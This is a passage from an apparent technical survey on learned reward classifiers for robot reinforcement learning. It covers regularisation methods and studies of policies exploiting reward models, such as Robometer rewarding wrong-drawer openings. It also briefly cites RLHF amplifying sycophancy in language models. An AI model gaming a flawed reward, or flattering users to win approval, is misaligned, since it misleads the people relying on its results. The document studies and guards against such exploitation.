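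A gradual slope can also lead the policy to a false spike. If the shadow covers the socket in every success frame, an equal blend of a success frame and a failure frame shows a half-dark shadow with the label 0.5. The classifier may then learn a reward that rises steadily as the shadow darkens, which would guide the policy to the spike from further away.

Chidambaram, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-Style Training*, describe another failure, in which mixup makes a network misclassify one of its own training examples. They trained a small network on three points in a line, with the outer two in one class and the middle one in the other. Blending the outer points produces inputs near the middle point with the wrong label. The network gave the middle point a 16% probability of belonging to the outer class with α = 1, and a 60% probability with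 α = 32.

A reward classifier that takes coordinates as input could have this problem, because blending a miss to the left with a miss to the right can give the coordinates of a successful insertion. Camera images are less vulnerable, since a blend of two misses shows two faint plugs rather than one plug in the socket. On three standard image collections, Chidambaram and colleagues found that even α = 1,024 changed training accuracy by less than one percentage point.

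### Limits on slope

A function f has a *Lipschitz constant* K if its output never changes faster than K times the distance between inputs:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ K × ‖x − x′‖

If a classifier has Lipschitz constant K, two inputs whose rewards differ by h must be at least h/K apart. For a classifier that takes the plug's position as input, with K = 0.1 per millimetre, a rise from 0.02 to 0.98 needs at least 9.6 mm. This prevents a spike of that height only 0.1 mm wide, but it also prevents the classifier from correctly rewarding a plug that clicks into place over the last millimetre, which needs a K of at least 0.96 per millimetre.

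A *gradient penalty* encourages such a limit by adding a term to the loss:

λ × average of (‖∇D‖ − k)²

Here ∇D is the gradient of the classifier's output with respect to its input, k is the target slope and λ is the penalty's strength. The original version uses k = 1 and measures the gradient at random points on the lines between real and generated examples. The penalty therefore limits the slope only around those points, and the slope can still be steep elsewhere.

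*Spectral normalisation* limits the slope of the logit everywhere. It divides each layer's weight matrix by its largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch the difference between two inputs. Neither the normalised layers nor the ReLUs can then enlarge a difference, so the logit of a simple network built from them has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. The logit can still keep rising with distance, as the last row of the first table shows.

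#### Why a shadow can cross the distance

For a camera-based classifier, distance is measured between images. If n pixels each change by c in a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, with values from 0 to 1, the distance is c√n.

| Change in the image | Pixels affected | Change per pixel | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug moves from beside the socket into it | 200 | 0.5 | 7.1 |
| Lamp dims slightly | 10,000 | 0.1 | 10.0 |
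| Arm's shadow falls across a fifth of the image | 2,000 | 0.3 | 13.4 |

For the score to rise by 0.96 when the plug goes in, K must be at least 0.96/7.1, or 0.136. The robot can cast the shadow by moving its arm a few centimetres, and the same K lets that shadow change the score by up to 1.8, more than the whole range from 0 to 1. Lowering K to 0.037 would limit the shadow's effect to 0.5, but then a real insertion could raise the score by only 0.26.

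### Evidence from imitation learning

Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis (2020) make the strongest case for gradient penalties in *Lipschitzness Is All You Need to Tame Off-Policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*. They argue that an overfitted discriminator gives high rewards in narrow peaks around the expert's data. Q-learning copies these peaks into the Q-function, and the policy then overfits to them. Methods that sum rewards over whole episodes are less prone to this, because a single peak has little effect on a long sum.

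They also analyse how the slope of the reward affects the slope of the Q-function. Suppose the reward has a slope of at most δ, and each step enlarges a small difference between two states by at most a factor L. After k steps, the discounted rewards differ by at most δ(γL)ᵏ per unit of initial difference. Summing over all steps bounds the slope of the Q-function by δ/(1 − γL), provided that γL is below 1. With γ = 0.99 and L = 1, the Q-function can be up to 100 times as steep as the reward. With L = 1.02, γL is above 1 and the sum has no finite limit. This may well happen in insertion, since a tiny difference in position decides whether the plug enters the socket or catches on its rim.

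Blondé and colleagues tested the gradient penalty on simulated robots that learned to balance or walk from ten demonstrations. The discriminator took joint positions and similar measurements as input. Without the penalty, policies trained from a replay buffer earned almost no reward. Spectral normalisation helped slightly, and combining it with label smoothing helped much more, but the policies still performed far worse than the expert. With the gradient penalty, they performed nearly as well as the expert, and adding label smoothing made little difference.

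The penalty mattered much less when policies learned only from fresh experience. Two of the five robots tested this way reached their best performance sooner without it, but it helped the other three, including the humanoid, which was the most complex.

*What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* reports experiments with more than 500,000 trained agents and seven discriminator regularisers. Spectral normalisation performed best overall, but dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network) and weight decay often did as well. Regularisation was important only for the humanoid and harder tasks.

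Blondé and colleagues reply that dropout and weight decay also make a network's output smoother, though less directly. Differences in tuning may explain the rest of the disagreement. The larger study found that the best regulariser depends strongly on the discriminator's learning rate, and that the best rate for the discriminator can be 100 to 300 times lower than the policy's. A discriminator that learns slowly has less chance to overfit, so it may need less explicit regularisation.

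*Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation* (2025) reports that spectral normalisation appeared to make training more stable. In the paper's real-robot experiment, weight decay appeared to help and also made choosing a model to deploy more reliable. These observations were made during development and were not tested for statistical significance.

Eysenbach and colleagues had less success with input noise, gradient penalties, mixup, weight decay and label smoothing. The improvements were generally small, and they left all five out of their final method. Their classifier replaces the Q-function instead of supplying a reward, so this result is weak evidence about reward classifiers.

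#### Smooth rewards learned in advance

Smoothing a frozen reward can leave the policy with too little guidance. Blondé and colleagues also tested random expert distillation, which learns how familiar each state is from the expert's data before policy training begins. It then rewards the policy for reaching familiar states. On every robot, policies stopped improving while still performing well below the expert. Once a policy behaved roughly like the expert, every state earned nearly the same reward.

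*Noise-Conditioned Energy-Based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (Diwan, Urain and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by learning several rewards in advance, each from expert data with a different amount of added noise. More noise gives a wider and smoother reward. Training starts with the widest reward, switches to a sharper one when the policy's average reward has risen enough, and switches back if the average falls. On simulated humanoid tasks such as walking and martial arts, NEAR performed comparably to a leading discriminator method. NEAR rewards resemblance to an expert's movements, so these experiments did not test whether it can detect a completed task.

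### Weight decay and early stopping

Weight decay adds a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖² to the loss, where w now stands for all the network's weights. Smaller weights usually make the output less steep. *Early stopping* has a similar effect because the weights have less time to grow. HIL-SERL's 100 training iterations act as early stopping, whether or not that was the reason for choosing 100.

Li and colleagues warn that both methods can create misleading peaks in the reward. In their maze example, neither method accounts for walls, so a smooth reward can rise towards a dead end that is close to the goal in a straight line.

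The maze does not show how often the problem occurs, and Hu and colleagues found that strong regularisation was essential for their robotic hand. The regulariser may be worth using despite its drawbacks when a task has few obstacles, or when the demonstrations already include a way round them.

If the network learns the spurious feature first, as in LaBonte and Muthukumar's analysis, early stopping may also end training before the network learns anything else.

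### Image augmentation

Augmentation trains the classifier on altered copies of each image with the label unchanged. The loss becomes the average of L(f(T(s)), y) over many draws of a random alteration T. This makes the reward less sensitive to the kinds of changes that T covers, but not to others. For example, randomly varying the brightness trains the classifier to give a scene the same score in bright and dim light.

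Augmenting the training images would not necessarily remove the plug robot's shadow. A uniform change in brightness affects the whole table, so a shadowed socket is still darker than its surroundings. The developer would have to paste artificial shadows onto images of both successes and failures, which requires knowing that shadows are the problem. Some alterations could also destroy the evidence of success. Blanking out a random patch may hide the plug, and blurring may erase the small visible difference between a seated plug and one resting on the rim.

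In the discriminator experiments described earlier, augmentation helped both GAIL and TRAIL considerably, but it did not stop GAIL's discriminator from relying on the gripper's colour.

### Small classifiers on fixed features

A developer can also limit what the classifier can learn, usually by freezing an image encoder φ and training only a small head on its output, for example with the logit w·φ(s) + b. The reward can then change only when the encoder's features change, so details that the encoder discards cannot cause false spikes.

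The encoder does not need to be trained. Eysenbach and colleagues found that random weights worked at least as well as trained ones on their image tasks, and made training much faster. Blondé and colleagues note that the ways earlier researchers had weakened a discriminator included using random features and reusing the Q-function's image layers.

A small head can still have plenty of capacity for a small dataset. If the encoder outputs 512 numbers, a linear head has 513 parameters and can fit any labelling of up to 513 frames, unless their feature vectors happen to be affinely dependent. HIL-SERL's 1,200 frames exceed that number but come from only about ten attempts. The head could separate ten successes from ten failures by almost any feature the encoder preserves, including the darkness of the socket.

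### RRPO: regularising a speech reward

*RRPO* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) combined several regularisers to stop a speech generator from exploiting an emotion classifier. The generator reads text aloud with a requested emotion, such as anger or happiness, and the classifier's output is its reward. Training passes the classifier's gradient directly to the generator, which makes any flaw in the classifier easy to find. The generator learned to add mouth clicks and harsh consonants that raised the reward but made the speech sound worse.

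The researchers fine-tuned the classifier with three additions:

- Label smoothing at 0.1. With five emotions, the target is 0.92 for the correct one and 0.02 for each of the others.
- A version of mixup that overlays part of one recording on another and weights the two labels according to the length and loudness of the overlay.
- *Adversarial training*, which shifts the classifier's internal features h by δ = 0.5 × ∇L/‖∇L‖, the direction that raises the loss L fastest, and then trains the classifier to give the right answer anyway.

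Twenty listeners rated the resulting speech from 1 to 5:

| Generator | Emotion | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.27 | 3.65 |
| Fine-tuned on emotional speech | 3.52 | 3.72 |
| Trained on the original reward | 3.65 | 3.61 |
| Trained on the regularised reward | 3.78 | 3.81 |

The original reward improved emotion but made the speech less natural than before, a typical sign of exploitation. The regularised reward improved both. Naturalness was 3.61 ± 0.13 with the original reward and 3.81 ± 0.09 with the regularised one, so the 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly.

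Wang and colleagues also added the regularisers one at a time and measured the classifier's accuracy on three other collections of emotional speech:

| Classifier | English (IEMOCAP) | Mandarin (MER2023) | Mandarin (ESD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.0% | 50.9% | 64.4% |
| With label smoothing | 66.8% | 51.4% | 72.8% |
| With mixup as well | 69.1% | 52.7% | 82.3% |
| With adversarial training as well | 68.0% | 54.8% | 81.7% |

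Mixup improved recognition accuracy the most on two of the collections, while adversarial training helped on one and slightly hurt on the others. Because the comparison measures accuracy, it does not show which regulariser stopped the clicks. It also does not include a classifier fine-tuned on the same recordings without regularisation, so some of the improvement may come from the fine-tuning itself.

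The researchers fine-tuned on 10,000 labelled recordings of one speaker, which they call a small dataset. The result is encouraging for reward classifiers in general, but it provides little evidence about one trained on ten insertions.

### Can regularisation remove a spurious feature?

If the shadow and the plug fit the training labels equally well, the loss is the same whichever one the classifier uses. The regulariser then determines which feature is used. This tends to be the one that separates the classes with the smallest weights or the gentlest slope, regardless of whether it is relevant to the task.

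A classifier with a limited slope can still rely more on the shadow than on the plug. Suppose every success frame has both the plug in the socket and the shadow, and every failure frame has neither. The two changes affect different pixels, so by the image distances above, the squared distance between a success and a failure is 50 for the plug plus 180 for the shadow. A linear classifier whose slope is limited to 1 separates the frames best by weighting each change in proportion to its squared distance, which gives the shadow 78% of the influence.

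| Camera frame | Score with a strong shadow | Score with a faint shadow |
|---|---|---|
| Plug inserted, with shadow | 0.9995 | 0.985 |
| Plug beside the socket, with shadow | 0.986 | 0.14 |
| Plug inserted, no shadow | 0.014 | 0.86 |

With the strong shadow, the classifier accepts the plug beside the socket and rejects a real insertion without the shadow. If the shadow darkens each pixel by 0.1 instead of 0.3, the classifier labels both correctly with the same regulariser. The regulariser therefore leads the classifier to rely on the plug only when the plug changes the image more than the shadow does. Weight decay has the same effect in a linear model, which is consistent with Bombari and Mondelli's result for regression.

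Mixup may not change which feature the classifier uses either. Chidambaram and colleagues prove that, for many linear models on separable data, mixup leads to the same classifier as ordinary training. In the two-frame example, both methods put the boundary at x = 0, and the resulting classifiers differ only in steepness.

Many spurious features are complex, and regularisation can help against these. For example, a discriminator that memorises the starting positions of blocks in 100 demonstrations needs a function with many narrow peaks, which a limit on slope makes harder to learn. Mixup and slope limits should therefore work better against memorised coincidences than against a simple feature, such as a large shadow that appears in every success.

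Regularisation can also make rare counterexamples more useful by preventing the kind of memorisation that Sagawa and colleagues found in large networks. This only works if the data contains some counterexamples.

Even with the strong shadow, the regularised classifier scores the real insertion above the near-miss because it uses both features. A classifier that relied on the shadow alone would score them equally. But the regularised classifier's scores, 0.9995 and 0.986, both still count as success at usual thresholds such as 0.8. A threshold of 0.99 would separate them, but the developer would need labelled near-misses to find it, and could then add those frames to the training set.

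### Keeping the policy close to its starting point

Another kind of regularisation leaves the classifier alone and limits how far training can change the policy. It subtracts a penalty from the reward:

expected reward − β × KL(π‖π₀)

The KL divergence measures how much the current policy π differs from the starting policy π₀, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If we treat an episode as a single choice of outcome, the best policy gives each outcome a probability proportional to its probability under π₀ times e^(r/β), where r is the outcome's reward.

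Suppose the starting policy inserts the plug in 30% of episodes and ends up under the shadow in 1%, and the classifier scores the insertion 0.95 and the shadow 0.98. With β = 0.1, the best policy inserts the plug 96% of the time and goes to the shadow 4% of the time. With β = 0.005, it goes to the shadow 93% of the time. The false reward is the same in both cases, and only the penalty for pursuing it differs. If a better classifier scored the shadow below 0.95, the policy would have no incentive to favour the shadow over the insertion at any β.

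Penalising the policy for moving away from its starting policy helps only if the starting policy already succeeds fairly often and rarely reaches states where the classifier gives falsely high reward. A policy trained to imitate demonstrations may meet both conditions, but staying close to an untrained policy would mostly preserve random movements.

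## Why an accurate reward model can still be exploited

Keeping a policy close to its starting point limits how much it exploits a false reward but doesn't remove the false reward. A larger reward model might remove it, because a classifier's ten training insertions cover few of the states a policy can reach, while the huge image collections used for pretraining include plugs, drawers and shadows in many settings. But pretraining alone is not enough. In the Assemble-Nut experiment, the pretrained vision-language model that Gumbsch and colleagues used as the reward gave more and more reward to a policy that never succeeded. Two other groups have fine-tuned models from the same family, Qwen3-VL, on large collections of robot videos.

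### RoboReward

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained a model that takes a video of a whole attempt and the instruction, and scores the attempt from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). Most of the 45,072 training examples come from Open X-Embodiment, a pooled collection of robot demonstrations. The rest come from RoboArena, where people scored real attempts by robot policies.

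The demonstrations are all successes, so the researchers made failures out of them in two ways. They kept the video and changed the instruction, so that a robot putting a pepper in a pot might get the instruction to clean the pot and a score of 1. They also kept the instruction and cut the video short. A language model then checked the new scores. Removing these artificial failures made the smaller of the two RoboReward models much worse. The table gives its average error on the five-point scale:

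| Training data | All test videos | RoboArena videos only |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Without shortened videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| Without shortened videos or changed instructions | 1.450 | 0.797 |

Training on RoboArena's real failures was enough for the model to score RoboArena's own test videos. But those failures all come from one type of robot, and the model did not learn from them how to score failures elsewhere.

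The larger model, RoboReward-8B, had the lowest error (0.665) of the 22 models tested. When it provided the rewards for a real robot arm, training raised success from 5% to 50% at moving a toy monkey and from 10% to 80% at opening a drawer, over 20 trials per task. When a person provided the rewards, success reached 75% and 90%.

In simulation, Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy on held-out attempts and the success of policies trained with it. They conclude that this accuracy is a good guide to how well a reward model will work in reinforcement learning.

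### Robometer

*ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) used over a million videos from 21 kinds of robot, along with some videos of people. Many show failed attempts that nobody has scored. For each frame, Robometer estimates the progress so far and the probability of success. It also predicts which of two videos better follows the instruction. This comparison makes the unscored failures usable, because a successful attempt is easy to rank above a failed one even when it is hard to say how far the failed one got.

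The success output is a classifier trained with cross-entropy. Only the last frame of a successful clip counts as a success, so a successful eight-frame clip contains seven failures and one success. Liang and colleagues reweight the classes in every batch to correct for this imbalance. They also pair videos of different tasks, show the model the instruction for one of them, and set the target progress of the other to zero. They create other artificial failures by playing part of a successful video backwards.

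To measure what real failures add, the researchers trained versions of the model on 1,709 successful simulated demonstrations, then added 1,929 failed attempts. They tested each version on new tasks. Ranking agreement is 1 if the model puts all the attempts at a task in the right order and 0 if its order is no better than chance.

| Training | Ranking agreement | Average score gap between success and failure |
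|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.63 | 0.11 |
| With comparisons between videos | 0.74 | 0.22 |
| With comparisons and failed attempts | 0.92 | 0.46 |

On real robots in new scenes, ranking agreement rose in the same order, from 0.31 to 0.54 to 0.64.

### Picking up the wrong object

Liang and colleagues then compared the two reward models on a real robot arm that had to move a bowl from a dish rack to a cluttered table. The starting policy succeeded 20% of the time. After 10,000 training steps, which took about 45 minutes, the policy trained with Robometer succeeded 85% of the time and the one trained with the smaller RoboReward model 55%.

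RoboReward often gave the maximum score when the robot moved something other than the bowl. That score ended the episode, so the robot got its reward without going on to move the bowl. During training, RoboReward produced 45 false positives and 6 true positives, while Robometer produced no false positives and 18 true positives.

With 20 trials per policy, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between 85% and 55% about 8% of the time, so the false positive counts are stronger evidence. The comparison also somewhat disadvantages RoboReward, because Lee and colleagues designed it to score finished attempts and here it had to judge unfinished ones too.

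### CriticHack

An attempt that performs the right action on the wrong object is a *wrong-object failure*. The bowl test suggests that Robometer had solved this problem. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CRITICHACK*, found that it had not. (This is a different team from HIL-SERL's, despite the surnames.)

The main task was to open the middle drawer of a simulated cabinet whose upper drawer was already slightly open. An attempt counted as a success if the middle drawer opened by at least 54 mm, and as a wrong-object failure if it did not and the upper drawer opened more than 20 mm further. The simulator's record of the drawers determined the outcome, so the measurements did not depend on any reward model.

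The researchers started from a policy that had learned from demonstrations, with 17.2% successes and 14.1% wrong-object failures. They trained copies of it on different rewards for 5,040 episodes each, then tested every copy on the same 512 starting conditions. The table gives the average change in percentage points:

| Reward | Training runs | Successes | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
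| Robometer's success probability | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| True completion, from the simulator | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The 95% interval for the last figure runs from −2.0 to +5.2, so training on true completion caused no clear rise in wrong-object failures, unlike all five Robometer runs. Three further runs with each of these two rewards gave similar results. Since the task, starting policy and training method were the same throughout, the difference must come from the reward.

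With Robometer, both the reward and the success rate rose, so a developer who watched only the success rate would have been pleased. In the classic kind of exploitation, as in the Assemble-Nut experiment, the reward rises but success does not.

The success rate also understates the damage, because a robot can open both drawers and still count as successful. Across all eight Robometer runs, about half of the extra successes also opened the upper drawer by more than 20 mm. With true completion, about a quarter did.

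Luo and colleagues also tested a second starting policy, which had already had some training on learned rewards. Comparing outcomes from the same starting conditions before and after five Robometer runs, they counted 302 ordinary failures that became successes and 189 that became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures, and 50 wrong-object failures became successes. The new wrong-object failures therefore came mostly from attempts that had already been failing, as the policy learned to open whichever drawer it could.

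#### On a physical robot

The researchers ran the first starting policy and some of its trained copies on a real arm with a matching cabinet, 120 trials per condition:

| Policy | Successes | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on true completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The gap in wrong-object failures between the two trained groups is 14.2 points, with a 95% interval from 4.2 to 25.0. All training was in simulation, so the result shows that the bad behavior carries over to a real robot, but it doesn't test training on real camera images. Robometer did score the real videos in much the same way. Before training, its scores averaged 0.59 for wrong-object failures and 0.10 for all attempts.

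#### The action without the object

Luo and colleagues scored the same videos again with other instructions to find out what Robometer was responding to. With "pick up the cup", nearly every score fell to about 0.01, so Robometer does use the instruction. With "open the top drawer", attempts that opened the middle drawer averaged 0.75, while those that opened the top drawer averaged 0.60. RoboReward-8B made the same mistake by a smaller margin. Neither model identified which drawer the instruction meant, although both recognised that the task was to open one.

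Both had trained on mismatched instructions, which were supposed to prevent this. A likely reason they didn't is that most mismatches are too easy to spot. If the video shows a pepper going into a pot and the instruction is to clean the pot, the model can reject the pair from the action alone. Luo and colleagues recommend adding hard negatives in which the robot performs the requested action on another object in the scene.

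### How a high AUROC hides the problem

A common measure of a reward model is its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, counting ties as half. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. On attempts by the first starting policy, Robometer's AUROC was 0.850, but it was 0.539 when successes were compared only with wrong-object failures.

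The overall figure is an average over two kinds of failure. Let λ be the share of failures that are wrong-object failures. Then

AUROC over all failures = λ × (AUROC against wrong-object failures) + (1 − λ) × (AUROC against other failures).

The formula is exact because choosing a random failure is the same as first choosing its kind, then choosing a random failure of that kind. Of the policy's 424 failures, 72 were wrong-object failures, so λ is 0.17. Robometer's AUROC was 0.539 against those 72 and 0.914 against the other 352, so its overall AUROC was 0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914, or 0.850.

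The sample contains so few wrong-object failures that they have little effect on the overall AUROC. It would still have been 0.76 if Robometer had scored every wrong-object failure above every success, and 0.93 if it had separated the two perfectly. For the second starting policy and the policies trained from it, Robometer ranked wrong-object failures above successes more often than not (AUROC 0.372), yet its overall AUROC was 0.813.

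This also explains how Lee and colleagues could find that more accurate reward models train better policies. They judged policies by success rate, which Robometer did raise in the drawer task. A reward model's average accuracy can predict how often a policy will succeed without predicting how it will fail.

A low error in a learned reward does not guarantee low *regret*, which is how far the trained policy falls short of the best possible one, measured by the true reward. Luo and colleagues cite *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025), by Fluri, Lang and others, for this general theoretical result.

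The plug robot from the KL penalty example shows this. Its starting policy inserted the plug in 30% of episodes (score 0.95) and left it under the shadow in 1% (score 0.98). If the classifier scores all other failures 0, its average error is only 0.025, mostly from scoring real insertions slightly too low. But a policy that maximises the score always leaves the plug under the shadow, so its true reward is 0 when it could have been 1. The average error was small because the starting policy rarely left the plug there.

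### Which outcomes training makes more frequent

Luo and colleagues explain the drawer results with the formula given earlier for the best policy under a KL penalty. To derive it, suppose the starting policy produces outcome i with probability qᵢ, and the outcome has reward rᵢ. Training looks for new probabilities pᵢ, adding up to 1, that maximise

Σ pᵢrᵢ − β Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ).

At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one outcome to another cannot bring any gain. The derivative with respect to pᵢ, which is rᵢ − β log(pᵢ/qᵢ) − β, must therefore be the same for every outcome. So log(pᵢ/qᵢ) equals rᵢ/β plus a constant, and

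pᵢ = qᵢ e^(rᵢ/β) / Σ qⱼ e^(rⱼ/β).

Training reweights what the policy already does, with more weight on outcomes that score higher. If β is large, the policy can change only a little. In that case e^(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, and the formula becomes

pᵢ ≈ qᵢ [1 + (rᵢ − r̄)/β],

where r̄ is the starting policy's average reward. Under this weak optimisation, an outcome becomes more frequent exactly when its mean reward is above the average. It does not have to beat success. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the same condition for language models that learn to agree with users' false beliefs.

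#### An example with three outcomes

The two starting policies in the drawer task show how much depends on small differences in score. For the first, Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and about 0.18 for other failures. For the second, the averages were 0.63, 0.70 and about 0.13. If every attempt scored exactly the average for its outcome, the formula would give these percentages:

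| Penalty β | First policy: successes | First policy: wrong-object failures | Second policy: successes | Second policy: wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17 | 14 | 23 | 17 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 23 | 36 | 30 |
| 0.1 | 61 | 37 | 41 | 59 |
| 0.02 | 85 | 15 | 4 | 96 |

With a strong penalty (β = 0.5), both policies succeed more often but also open the wrong drawer more often. Most of their attempts used to be ordinary failures with very low scores, and both of these outcomes replace some of those failures. With a weak penalty (β = 0.02), almost no ordinary failures are left to replace, so each policy shifts toward whichever of the other two outcomes scores higher. For the second policy, that is opening the wrong drawer, and its success rate falls sharply.

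Real scores vary within each outcome, so under strong optimisation the highest scores matter more than the averages. The researchers saw a collapse of this kind in more restricted training, where the policy could only choose among 24 fixed patterns of random noise that steered its movements. In one run that used Robometer's score, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 and wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54.

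#### How well the formula fits

In the restricted experiments, predicted and measured changes in wrong-object failures had a rank correlation of 0.89 across 26 settings. The researchers chose β for each setting to match the measured increase in reward from training, so the formula only had to predict how that increase would be divided among the outcomes.

The formula is less exact when training can change the whole policy, because the policy can learn movements it never made before. For the first starting policy and Robometer's reward, the formula predicted 9.7 points more successes and 7.2 points more wrong-object failures, while training produced average increases of 10.0 and 10.2 points over eight runs. For some other rewards, the formula predicted about twice the gain in successes that training produced.

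### Outcomes that compete with each other

In the drawer task, a wrong-object failure can replace any other attempt, so the overall average is the right comparison. A second task needed a different comparison. A robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The starting policy largely chose a cube by its position, whatever its colour, so switching to the other position would make it stack the other cube. Stacking the decoy therefore competed with stacking the target, and the relevant comparison was between the scores for those two outcomes.

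The reward model Robometer gave higher scores to cubes taken from the second position. Luo and colleagues predicted that training would increase wrong-object stacks only if a decoy cube, nearly the same red as the target, was in that position. When it was, wrong-object stacks rose from 20% to 69%. When the two cubes swapped places, with the same reward model and instruction, wrong-object stacks fell from 18% to zero and success rose to 88%.

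In a third arrangement, the target was in the first position and the decoy was sometimes nearly red and sometimes blue. Robometer scored stacks of the blue decoy very low. The policy chose the same position for both colours, so the low scores for blue made it more likely to choose the target. The researchers predicted no increase in wrong-object stacks, which again fell to zero.

### A check before training

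The rule needs only the starting policy's attempts, so a developer can apply it before spending anything on training:

1. Run the starting policy on a set of test conditions.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the reward model.
4. Reject the reward model if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they compete with.

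In the experiments, this took 120 to 512 attempts, at most about a tenth of one training run. A simulator can supply the labels, and on a real robot a person can supply them by watching the videos.

The table shows all nine studies in which Luo and colleagues trained the whole policy. The comparison score is the average over all attempts for the drawer task and over successful stacks for the stacking task. In the two studies with a re-rendered reward, Robometer scored edited images, as explained below.

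| Study | Wrong-object score | Comparison score | Increase predicted? | Wrong-object failures before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | Yes (after training) | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, RoboReward-8B | 0.95 | 0.79 | Yes | 14% → 26% |
| Drawer, Robometer's recipe | 0.70 | 0.63 | Yes | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, second starting policy, Robometer | 0.70 | 0.34 | Yes (after training) | 17% → 20% |
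| Drawer, re-rendered reward | 0.19 | 0.27 | No | 14% → 16% |
| Stacking, decoy in second position | 0.67 | 0.55 | Yes | 20% → 69% |
| Stacking, decoy in first position | 0.52 | 0.73 | No | 18% → 0% |
| Stacking, two decoy colours | 0.45 | 0.67 | No | 18% → 0% |
| Stacking, re-rendered reward | 0.01 | 0.55 | No | 20% → 0% |

All nine predictions were right, and the researchers made seven of them before training. That is a good record, but it covers only two simulated tasks, with one to eight training runs per reward. The studies also share starting policies and reward models, so the tests are not independent.

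Choosing the right comparison requires some knowledge of the policy. In the seventh and eighth rows, wrong-object stacks scored well above the average of *all* attempts (0.34 and 0.30). A developer who used that average, as in the drawer task, would have wrongly predicted an increase in both cases. Luo and colleagues compared them with successful stacks instead because they had seen that the starting policy chose objects by position.

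The check also requires a developer to think of a failure, such as "opens another drawer", before labeling it, and the starting policy has to fail that way often enough to give a usable average. The plug robot's operator might never think of "plug beside the socket under the shadow", and the check would then pass a classifier that rewards it. Looking through the highest-scoring attempts, as in VICE-RAQ, does not require naming a failure in advance. When the researchers ranked nearly 21,000 attempts from the second starting policy and its trained versions by Robometer's score, 13 of the top 16 were wrong-object failures.

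### Repairing the reward

Stopping training early does not help much, because successes and wrong-object failures rose together at every checkpoint during training from the second starting policy. Nor does comparing the scores for two instructions. When the researchers subtracted the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for "open the middle drawer", the difference was higher for wrong-object failures than for successes about 80% of the time.

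Their own fix is a *re-rendered reward*. After each attempt, the software takes the simulator's record of the eight moments shown to Robometer and puts every object the instruction doesn't name back in its original place. It then redraws the images and has Robometer score those instead. If the robot opened the upper drawer, the new images show that drawer as it was at the start, so the robot gets no credit for moving it.

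Across three runs in the drawer task, the re-rendered reward raised successes by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9 points, about the same as training on true completion. In the stacking arrangement where Robometer had raised wrong-object stacks to 69%, the re-rendered reward eliminated them and raised success from 19% to 82%. On the physical robot, policies trained with it succeeded about as often as those trained with the ordinary Robometer reward, but had wrong-object failures in 10.8% of trials instead of 24.2%.

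Two further tests show that the improvement depends on returning the objects. Redrawing the images without moving anything back did not change the problem. Withholding reward whenever an unnamed object had moved more than 1 mm was too strict, because 85 of the starting policy's 88 successful attempts had also nudged another drawer. Training on that rule cut successes from 88 to 25 out of 512.

The re-rendered reward needs no labels, but it needs a simulator that can restore and edit past states, so it cannot provide rewards for training on a real robot. It also removes only the credit for moving the wrong object. The plug robot's false positive involves the right object in the wrong place, and the re-rendered images would still show the plug beside the socket.

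A small classifier can do the same job if its training data includes the right failures. For the second starting policy, Luo and colleagues trained a linear classifier on image features from the policy's own cameras, using 384 labelled attempts, 288 of them from policies trained during development. Policies trained on this classifier alone gained 15.8 points in success, with no rise in wrong-object failures. Multiplying the classifier's output by Robometer's score gave a gain of 15.5 points, while Robometer alone, which was trained on a million videos of other tasks, gave 8.4.
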